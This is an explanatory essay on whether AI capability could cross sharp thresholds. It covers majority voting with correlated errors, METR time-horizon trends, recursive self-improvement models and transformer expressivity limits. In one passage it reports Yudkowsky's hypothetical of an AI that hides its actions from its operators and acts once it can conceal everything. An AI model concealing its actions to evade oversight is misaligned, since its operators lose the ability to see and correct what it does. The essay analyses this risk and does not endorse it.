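Error correction can have a threshold in the strict sense. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question three times, and each attempt is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least two attempts are, which happens with probability

3e² − 2e³

If errors are independent, taking a majority vote of three attempts lowers an error rate of 0.4 to 0.35. Taking a majority vote of three such results, which requires nine attempts in total, lowers it to 0.28. The same process raises an error rate of 0.6 to 0.65 and then to 0.72. Repeating the process further lowers error rates that start below one half and raises those that start above it.

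| Rounds of voting | Attempts | Starting at 40% errors | Starting at 49% | Starting at 51% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 35% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 9 | 28% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 72% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.002% | 33% | 67% | 99.998% |
| 12 | 531,441 | practically 0% | 0.08% | 99.92% | practically 100% |

This closely resembles the cannonballs fired at 0.99 and 1.01 times escape velocity. Systems with error rates of 49% and 51% look the same at first but end up as far apart as possible. In practice the change would be less abrupt, because a system with an error rate just below 50% needs half a million attempts to benefit fully.

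Voting could also greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. A system that makes errors on 1% of steps completes a 69-step task half the time. Voting among three independent attempts at each step would raise that length to about 2,300 steps, and using nine attempts would raise it to about 2.6 million.

The threshold at an error rate of one half comes from majority voting, and other kinds of error correction don't necessarily have it. If a reliable test can identify a right answer, only one attempt has to succeed. With an error rate of 0.6 per attempt, three attempts all fail only 22% of the time, whereas a majority vote among them would be wrong more often than a single attempt. Programmers can often run such a test, but someone choosing a research topic usually can't.

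### When copies make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that attempts go wrong independently, which is unlikely for copies of one model. They have the same parameters and learned from the same data, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that a majority vote can do worse than the average voter if errors are correlated. Suppose three voters are each wrong 40% of the time, and whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too. The majority is then wrong 60% of the time.

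A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N voters whose errors have correlation ρ are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.9, 30 voters are worth 1.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports almost exactly this for small models making rough numerical estimates: 30 answers from one model were typically worth 1.08 independent answers. The random part of each answer was independent, as the theory requires, but the model's average answer to a question was itself wrong, and asking again couldn't change that. Mixing different models helped only a little, with 30 answers worth about 1.65.

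When voters share errors, voting still lowers individual error rates below one half and raises those above it, but crossing one half no longer makes much difference. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate for an unlimited number of voters whose errors partly come from a common hidden cause. If that cause accounts for half of the variation, voting lowers an individual error rate of 40% only to 36%. It lowers 49% to 48.6% and raises 51% to 51.4%. Without shared errors, those last two rates would become 0% and 100%.

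Votes by real models fit this picture fairly well. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on yes-or-no screening tasks. A statistical model with correlated errors predicted the committees' results considerably better than one with independent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

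Voting works much better on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems, where wrong lines of reasoning often lead to different answers. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly on the running totals, and much less than letting the model use the same amount of text for reasoning. Copies of a model can therefore correct some of each other's mistakes, but there is little evidence that they can do so without limit.

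### One missing part

Third, a small improvement can cause a large change when a system already has nearly everything it needs. Suppose a system can do a job only if ten abilities all work. If nine work 90% of the time and the last works 1% of the time, the system succeeds in 0.4% of cases. Raising the last ability to 90% increases the success rate to 35%, a 90-fold improvement. The average of the ten abilities rises only from 81% to 90%, so a broad index might show nothing unusual.

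Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the last missing piece, and that the company that finds it might suddenly pull ahead of its rivals. If the piece is long-term memory, for instance, an agent without it might do each day's work well but be of little use on a year-long project.

In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether smooth progress in technology brings smooth progress in its effects. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has predecessors. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, and the Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane. But those prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He thought 95% of the necessary technology might not bring even 10% of the impact.

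Society can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if testing and approval take up nearly all of the time. He also considers an AI that wants to act against its operators. It would wait if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, because they would still catch it, but it might act at once if it could hide everything. A small gain in skill would then cause a complete change in behaviour.

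The usual reply is that people do whatever AI can't. If a project consists of 100 tasks and AI can do five of them, people do the other 95. Later, AI does 15 and people do 85. The system is useful throughout because people supply the missing parts. People can also make up for compounding errors. An agent that is 99% accurate per step finishes a 500-step job without a mistake only 0.7% of the time. If somebody checks its work every 50 steps and has it redo any stretch that contains a mistake, it finishes after about 17 stretches on average, compared with a minimum of ten.

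This is a strong reply for work that people can divide up and check, but even then the project's speed doesn't rise quite smoothly as AI improves. Suppose the 100 tasks take people equally long and have to be done in order, and AI does its share 50 times faster than people. The project then goes almost twice as fast when AI does half the tasks, 8.5 times as fast when it does 90, 34 times as fast when it does 99, and 50 times as fast when it does all of them. Most of the gain comes with the last ten tasks, even though people do whatever AI can't. Whether that looks like a jump depends on how long AI takes to learn those ten. The reply also doesn't cover Yudkowsky's deceptive AI, since its operators would not knowingly help it hide.

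### What METR's time horizons show

METR's measurements are the best available test of these mechanisms because they cover tasks of very different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, though the model itself may need much less time. In January, METR (2026) published estimates based on 228 tasks.

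| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

Over the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, which means it grew 3.6-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, or 17-fold a year. The pace before 2024 must have been slower than the overall figure, since that figure includes the fast years. METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for the period since 2024, so the exact rate depends on the tasks. (METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026.)

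If compounding errors explain the horizon, a constant doubling time means errors per hour of work halve at regular intervals. The series then shows errors falling steadily, and faster from about 2024, with no sudden escape. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, attributes the faster pace to growing spending on reinforcement learning, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027 once such training uses a sizable share of computing power.

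Part of the growth in AI time horizons may come from how they are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with the time people need. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their horizons multiplied faster than their underlying ability did.

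METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The strongest models now solve most of the set, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which they would fail half the time. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Models could therefore cross a threshold at, say, 30 hours without it showing clearly in the series.

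The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new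 AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

This uneven result is roughly what we would expect if judgment were a missing part. It also suggests that people will keep choosing the projects while AI does more of the coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, argues that time horizons on real research work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's trend implies. It adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of that trend predict.

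### Could the time horizon become infinite?

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially and to exceed every limit by a finite date. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The model's underlying ability might still be finite even then.

A small improvement can have a large effect if the risk of failure falls fast enough during a task. Suppose an agent's risk of failure halves with every hour of work. If the risk is 32% in the first hour, the agent's chance of still being on track falls below one half in the fifth hour. If the risk starts two points lower, at 30%, that chance never falls below 51%, so the agent's 50% horizon is infinite. The agent would still be unreliable, because its 80% horizon is less than an hour.

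The argument depends on the failure rate falling quickly, and Zhao's analysis found no clear evidence that it falls at all. The historical trend also gives the argument little support. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, becomes infinite at a finite date. The faster growth since 2024 is consistent with a gradual approach to such a date, but equally consistent with a single change of pace. Distinguishing between the two would take several more doublings, each quicker than the last, and much of that growth would be above 16 hours.

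### Where would these thresholds lie?

None of these mechanisms has to produce a threshold at human level. Voting helps when a system is right more than half the time, whether or not a person would do better. The accuracy a system needs for a long job depends on the job's length. Many jobs are the length they are because people do them, so AI may become able to do several of them at about the same time. It would still become able to do a two-hour job and a two-month job at different times.

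METR's data offer a rough check. The people in its original study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. By that standard, o3 passed them in 2025 with a horizon of about two hours, and later models kept improving at much the same pace. These people were contractors who were new to the projects, so they are an imperfect measure of human level, but nothing special seems to have happened when AI passed them.

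The missing-part argument gives a better reason to treat human level as a threshold. Once AI can do the last task in a project that still needed a person, nobody has to wait for that person. This happens when AI becomes good enough at the required skill it is worst at. That point would come at different times for different kinds of work, and it might never come for work that people insist on supervising.

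## Could AI that improves AI create a threshold?

The mechanisms described so far would operate even if people did all the work of improving AI. If AI systems do some of that work, each improvement can help produce the next, and this kind of feedback can have an exact critical point. That point is the closest thing in AI to escape velocity, and the idea is almost as old as the electronic computer.

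### From self-reproducing machines to the intelligence explosion

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. A machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce, and some of their descendants have become far more complex. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can only make simpler machines, while machines above it can make ones more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive. He did not connect this critical size with human intelligence.

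Alan Turing came closer to doing so in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he compared the mind to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, so that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory, which places his critical point within the human range. He considered animal minds clearly subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

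The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Good's machine is far above human level from the start, so his argument doesn't show that a machine at human level would be enough to start an explosion. The explosion doesn't follow automatically either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a better designer may face a harder design problem, because the easy improvements are gone. The outcome depends on whether the designer's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

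### Improvements that lead to further improvements

Suppose each improvement in AI leads on average to k further improvements. As with ideas that lead to other ideas, the total number of improvements, including the first, is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and unlimited once k reaches 1.

This has the same form as the escape formula. Excluding the initial improvement, the total is k/(1 − k), and the cannonball's height in Earth radii is x²/(1 − x²). The two are equal when k = x², the share of the escape energy that the ball has at launch. A ball fired at 99% of escape speed has 98% of that energy and rises 49 Earth radii. Similarly, at k = 0.98, one improvement leads to 49 more.

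A cannonball gets all its energy at launch, however, while k can change as AI improves. The length of each round of improvements also matters. At k = 1.01, each round is 1% larger than the last, so it takes about 70 rounds for their size to double. If each round takes six months, doubling takes 35 years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a speed limit from the time each round takes. However much money and effort go into research, the effect of an improvement can't grow by a factor of more than its reproduction number (the paper's version of k) in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, that means at most 2.25-fold growth a year.

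A whole industry can also pass the critical point even if no single company has. Suppose there are three laboratories, and an improvement at one leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.25 at each of the others, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has a k of 0.6, well below 1, but the three together have a k of 1.1.

### When AI does the research

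Economists use a more detailed model, which Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to describe innovation in general. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. Let R be the amount of research input. Then the growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra research input speeds up progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% if research input stays the same.

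While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. If AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1.

The table takes λ = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

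| β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | about 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | about 11% longer | 16.7 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. This is hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues trace discussion of it in AI to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. They add that in finite natural systems, such growth normally slows into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that would become infinite in finite time. They focus mainly on a weaker condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

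In the first few years, it would be hard to tell which case we were in. The third doubling would end after 2.8 years at r = 1.2 and after 3.3 years at r = 0.8, and noisy measurements could easily hide a gap of just over six months.

AI may also do only part of the research. When doubling A multiplies research input by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1, progress accelerates by itself only if s · r is above 1. At r = 1.2, s has to exceed 0.83, so AI must supply most of the research effort. At r = 0.8, even complete automation isn't enough.

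Feedback below the critical point still speeds up progress. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, feedback eventually multiplies the rate of software growth they would produce alone by 1/(1 − s · r). The growth rate doubles when s · r is 0.5 and rises tenfold when it is 0.9. AI research could therefore become much faster without ever being able to accelerate on its own.

### Which side of 1?

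When software and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling every year, which puts r at 1, exactly at the threshold.

Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. After working on the question with Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in a model with Thomas Houlden. Researchers at Epoch AI found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and values above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. The loop would die out quickly at the bottom of Davidson's range and be explosive at the top, so these estimates can't settle whether the threshold exists.

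The model also assumes that more AI researchers mean proportionally more research, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and similar work, and 10% on final training runs. Suppose experiments account for half of all research effort and the supply of chips is fixed. Then s can't exceed 0.5 even with no human researchers left, and r would have to be above 2.

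Those who expect an explosion can reply that better researchers choose better experiments, and that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. How much this helps depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure this from past changes in prices, but their results were inconclusive.

A second difficulty is that AI may improve some parts of the software much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls only to 50.5% of the original amount, and no further progress on that process can bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts," in which progress is fast on whatever AI can improve, then stalls when the rest becomes the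 bottleneck.

Better algorithms may also be useful only with more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would do nothing for a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. AI researchers with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well without more chips.

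In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects to the inference from automated AI research to superintelligence, though he calls it natural. He argues that a system can't become good at solving problems without a source of problems, and he thinks only slow, expensive work in the real world supplies them. Similarly, in one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, the loop needs only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, so those could accelerate while broader abilities and the economy did not. They add that narrow progress might spill over into broader abilities, for instance if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

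Revenue from AI could make the threshold easier to reach. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, considers what happens when AI also speeds up the rest of the economy. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the software loop, so the total can pass 1 even when no single loop does. They expect the economic loops to be slower because factories and power stations take time to build.

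### How strong is the loop now?

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company where people wrote all the code in 2021, started copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and started letting agents write and edit whole files in 2025. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from that report, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

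In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That isn't surprising, because if AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one task after another, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster.

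Ramez Naam, in his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites results on real research tasks inside OpenAI, which he reads as flat. In a paper from the same month, 22 researchers are more worried. On some of their extrapolations, which they call tentative, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months. Both views can be right, because AI's contribution to improving AI can be weak now and strong in two years.

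Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to measure the loop. They multiply three quantities:

1. the return to research, r, which they set at 1;
2. the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
3. the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is roughly 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 if each index point raises research effort by at least 15%. The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product is about 0.56. For the product to exceed 1, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

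As Cunningham and colleagues say, the fourfold gain is probably too high because it comes from people's own impressions. It also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per index point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. A fourfold gain is two doublings. If the second took only the last four points, the recent rate was about 19% per point, already above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold depends heavily on which one is used. The table keeps their other assumptions, including a yearly tripling of research input.

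| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | about 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | about 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | about 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research input may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

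So the loop is probably still below the critical point, but the evidence is thin. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The second of the three numbers is the most useful one still missing, and AI companies are best placed to measure it.

### A formal definition of escape velocity

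*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines "escape velocity" for AI mathematically. Its scale is modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they use. It runs from fixed automation at level 0 through "baby AGI" at level 3 and full AGI at level 4 to superintelligence at level 5. The paper combines scores on up to ten abilities, such as planning, memory and self-revision, into a single capability score, C, between 0 and 1.

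One version of the definition uses the shortfall, 1 − C. A system has escape velocity v if every unit of resources it spends on improving itself raises −ln(1 − C) by at least v. At v = 0.1, the shortfall shrinks by at least 9.5% per unit, so a system that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.99 within about 39 units. Such a system will reach any target below 1 with finite resources, which Chojecki calls capability escape.

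Rate escape is a stronger condition and concerns how fast the system improves. Let q be its rate of improvement, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The condition is that q rises, per unit of resources, by at least

a · (1 − q)^b

where a is positive and b lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, q goes from 0 to its ceiling within 20 units. If b were 1, the gap would keep shrinking by the same percentage and never close. Chojecki proves that a baby AGI with rate escape will become a full AGI and then a superintelligence in finite time, given some further assumptions.

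The proof depends almost entirely on those assumptions. One is that every ability below its target keeps improving at or above some fixed rate. Another is that the system's lead over human experts keeps growing at a minimum rate until it is large enough. Together they rule out improvement becoming ever harder, which is the main point in dispute. Rate escape as Chojecki states it also can't hold forever, because a score capped at 1 can't keep rising at a minimum rate.

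Capability escape has little in common with escape velocity in physics, because any positive v qualifies. At v = 0.001 the system needs 3,900 units instead of 39, but it still arrives. It is like a craft that leaves Earth at walking pace with its engine running, and the condition amounts to requiring that the engine never stop. Chojecki tested no real systems, so the paper offers a vocabulary for measuring self-improvement but no evidence that any AI has reached escape velocity or will.

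### Would the critical point lie at human level?

In the growth model, whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much AI adds to research, how quickly research gets harder, and how much chips and experiments limit progress. Nothing in the model refers to human ability.

The numerical scenarios in *Recursive Criticality* illustrate this. Each starts in 2026, with AGI 24 years away if there is no feedback. The feedback strengths were chosen to show different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts. The starting values in the second column follow from the paper's formulas.

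| Strength of feedback | Reproduction number at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the two fastest scenarios, the system is above the critical point from the beginning, long before AGI. At a strength of 3, it rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI. The system doesn't cross the critical point on reaching AGI in any of these scenarios.

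There is still a reason to expect AI research to speed up near human level, because people stop limiting its speed once AI can do the last part that needed them. The level that matters here is human level at AI research, which a system may reach well before or after it reaches human level at other things. If r is below 1, removing the human limit would speed research up without making it self-sustaining.

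In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe feedback loops as a common cause of threshold effects, and think it decently likely that AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But they say their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone requires only that AI keeps getting better until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly, and with or without a threshold. For them, the possibility of a threshold is mainly a reason to act early, since there may be little time left once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

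The growth model doesn't require a new architecture either. Today's systems could pass the critical point if they contributed enough to research, and a new architecture could still leave the reproduction number below 1. But architecture may affect how long self-sustaining progress lasts. In *Recursive Criticality*, each paradigm has a frontier, and research gets harder as AI approaches it. At a feedback strength of 3, the reproduction number has fallen back to about 0.75 by the time AI reaches AGI. A breakthrough that moved the frontier 50% farther out would double that number to about 1.5 and start a new period of amplification.

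AI could make that breakthrough itself, but it may be slow to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. AI-driven progress could therefore be fast within the present paradigm but slow down when it needed a new one.

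## Why do some researchers say today's architecture cannot reach human level?

Even if there is no threshold, AI could improve smoothly and still stop short of human level because today's systems lack something. Many researchers think these systems do lack something, but they disagree about what it is. When they blame "the architecture", they often mean the training method or a missing component rather than the structure of the network itself.

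### What researchers expect from scaling

The best-known survey on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It accompanied the society's March 2025 report on the future of the field, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). TechSpot reports that 76% of the 475 researchers who answered thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current AI models would lead to AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* says the question was about scaling "current approaches", a broader term that covers every method in use at the time.

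A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but who answered matters more. About 67% of the respondents worked in universities and only 19% in companies, and 53% were from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Companies build the most capable systems, so their staff see results that academics don't, but those staff also have a financial interest in the answer. All the respondents answered before GPT-5 and the models of 2026 appeared.

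"Current approaches" have changed since then, too. Developers used to spend most of their computing power on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages, often involving reinforcement learning, have started to use as much computing power or more. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said much the same to Patel in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He was relying on Twitter posts, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) calls a sketchy source. So the 76% could be right that the methods of early 2025 would never scale to AGI, and transformers could still get there with newer training.

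Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there is a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods are insufficient for human-level AGI. This is their impression, not a survey result. They count better memory, continual learning and more practice at making decisions as "evolutions" of the present paradigm, and think some of these will be necessary. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture, and leave open whether AGI needs one. A researcher can therefore agree that today's methods are insufficient and still expect a transformer with additions to reach human level.

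### What a transformer provably can't do

Brooks's aircraft can't fly to the Moon because its wings need air. The closest parallel to this limit for transformers comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

Suppose someone lines up five different cups and reads out a long list of rearrangements, each applied to the result of the one before. A network with a fixed number of layers can follow only so many rearrangements one at a time before it runs out of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can't work out where every cup ends up for lists of every length. Such a transformer also can't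 always tell whether a set of one-way roads leads from one town to another. The proofs rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

A shortcut for the cups is to merge the first and second rearrangements into one, the third and fourth into another, and so on, then keep merging the results in pairs until one is left. A list of 128 rearrangements takes seven rounds of merging, and a list of a million takes only 20. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve both problems if its number of layers grows in the same way, with the logarithm of the input's length. A deep network might therefore handle quite long lists, but any given transformer fails beyond some length.

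A transformer can also write out a chain of thought before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so the computation gets deeper as the text gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds.

| Steps written before the answer | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a shallow computation can solve |
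| In proportion to the logarithm of the length | about 10 | Little more, if anything |
| In proportion to the length | about 1,000 | Follow the cups through a list of any length |
| In proportion to its square | about 1,000,000 | Tell whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| Up to any fixed power of the length | no single figure | Solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

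"Polynomial time" means that the time needed to solve a problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, which covers most of the calculations people find practical. In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer can't erase anything, so to read the current place on the tape, it looks back through its text for the last thing it wrote there.

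These results assume a slight change to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to look things up in earlier text. They show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), they examine two faster options, adding blank tokens and running the same layers repeatedly. Both add power, but less than a chain of thought does.

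Recent experiments fit the theory well. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible answers, using lists of up to 128 moves. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every move solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased those notes just before the answer, the same models fell to chance, or one in 60. Models without notes did well on short lists but failed on long ones, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed.

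He and colleagues then erased the reasoning of publicly available models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. This suggests that the models do much of their computation in the text they write. The result is weaker evidence than the cups, because nobody knows how well the best possible network could do on those problems in a single pass.

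The theorems apply to models that must answer at once, and a person who had to name the final order of the cups at once would fail too. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the leading models have written out their reasoning, which in principle lets them solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Like Turing completeness, this is a weak guarantee, because someone or something still has to find the right program. Genewein and colleagues say that letting today's models reason for longer soon stops helping. So nobody has proved whether transformers can reach human level, and the rest of the argument is about what training can get them to do.

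### Learning on the job

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, were continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows (the text a model can take into account at one time), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year, so he evidently doesn't think these breakthroughs will take long. OpenAI's Sam Altman also named continual learning as what was missing when he presented GPT-5 in August 2025.

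Developers freeze a model's parameters before release, so it learns nothing lasting from its work. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from the same month, compares this with a first day at a new job, when every small task takes research because a new employee doesn't yet know where anything is. People get past that stage, but current models remain in it.

Nothing in a transformer's structure forces developers to freeze it. They could keep training it after every job, but they would face several problems, mostly of training method. New training tends to overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One job also supplies very few examples by the standards of AI training. If thousands of copies learn different jobs, somebody has to merge what they have learned. The blogger doubts that an apprentice accountant and an apprentice therapist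 would combine well into one network, and points out that the accountant's knowledge would include its clients' secrets.

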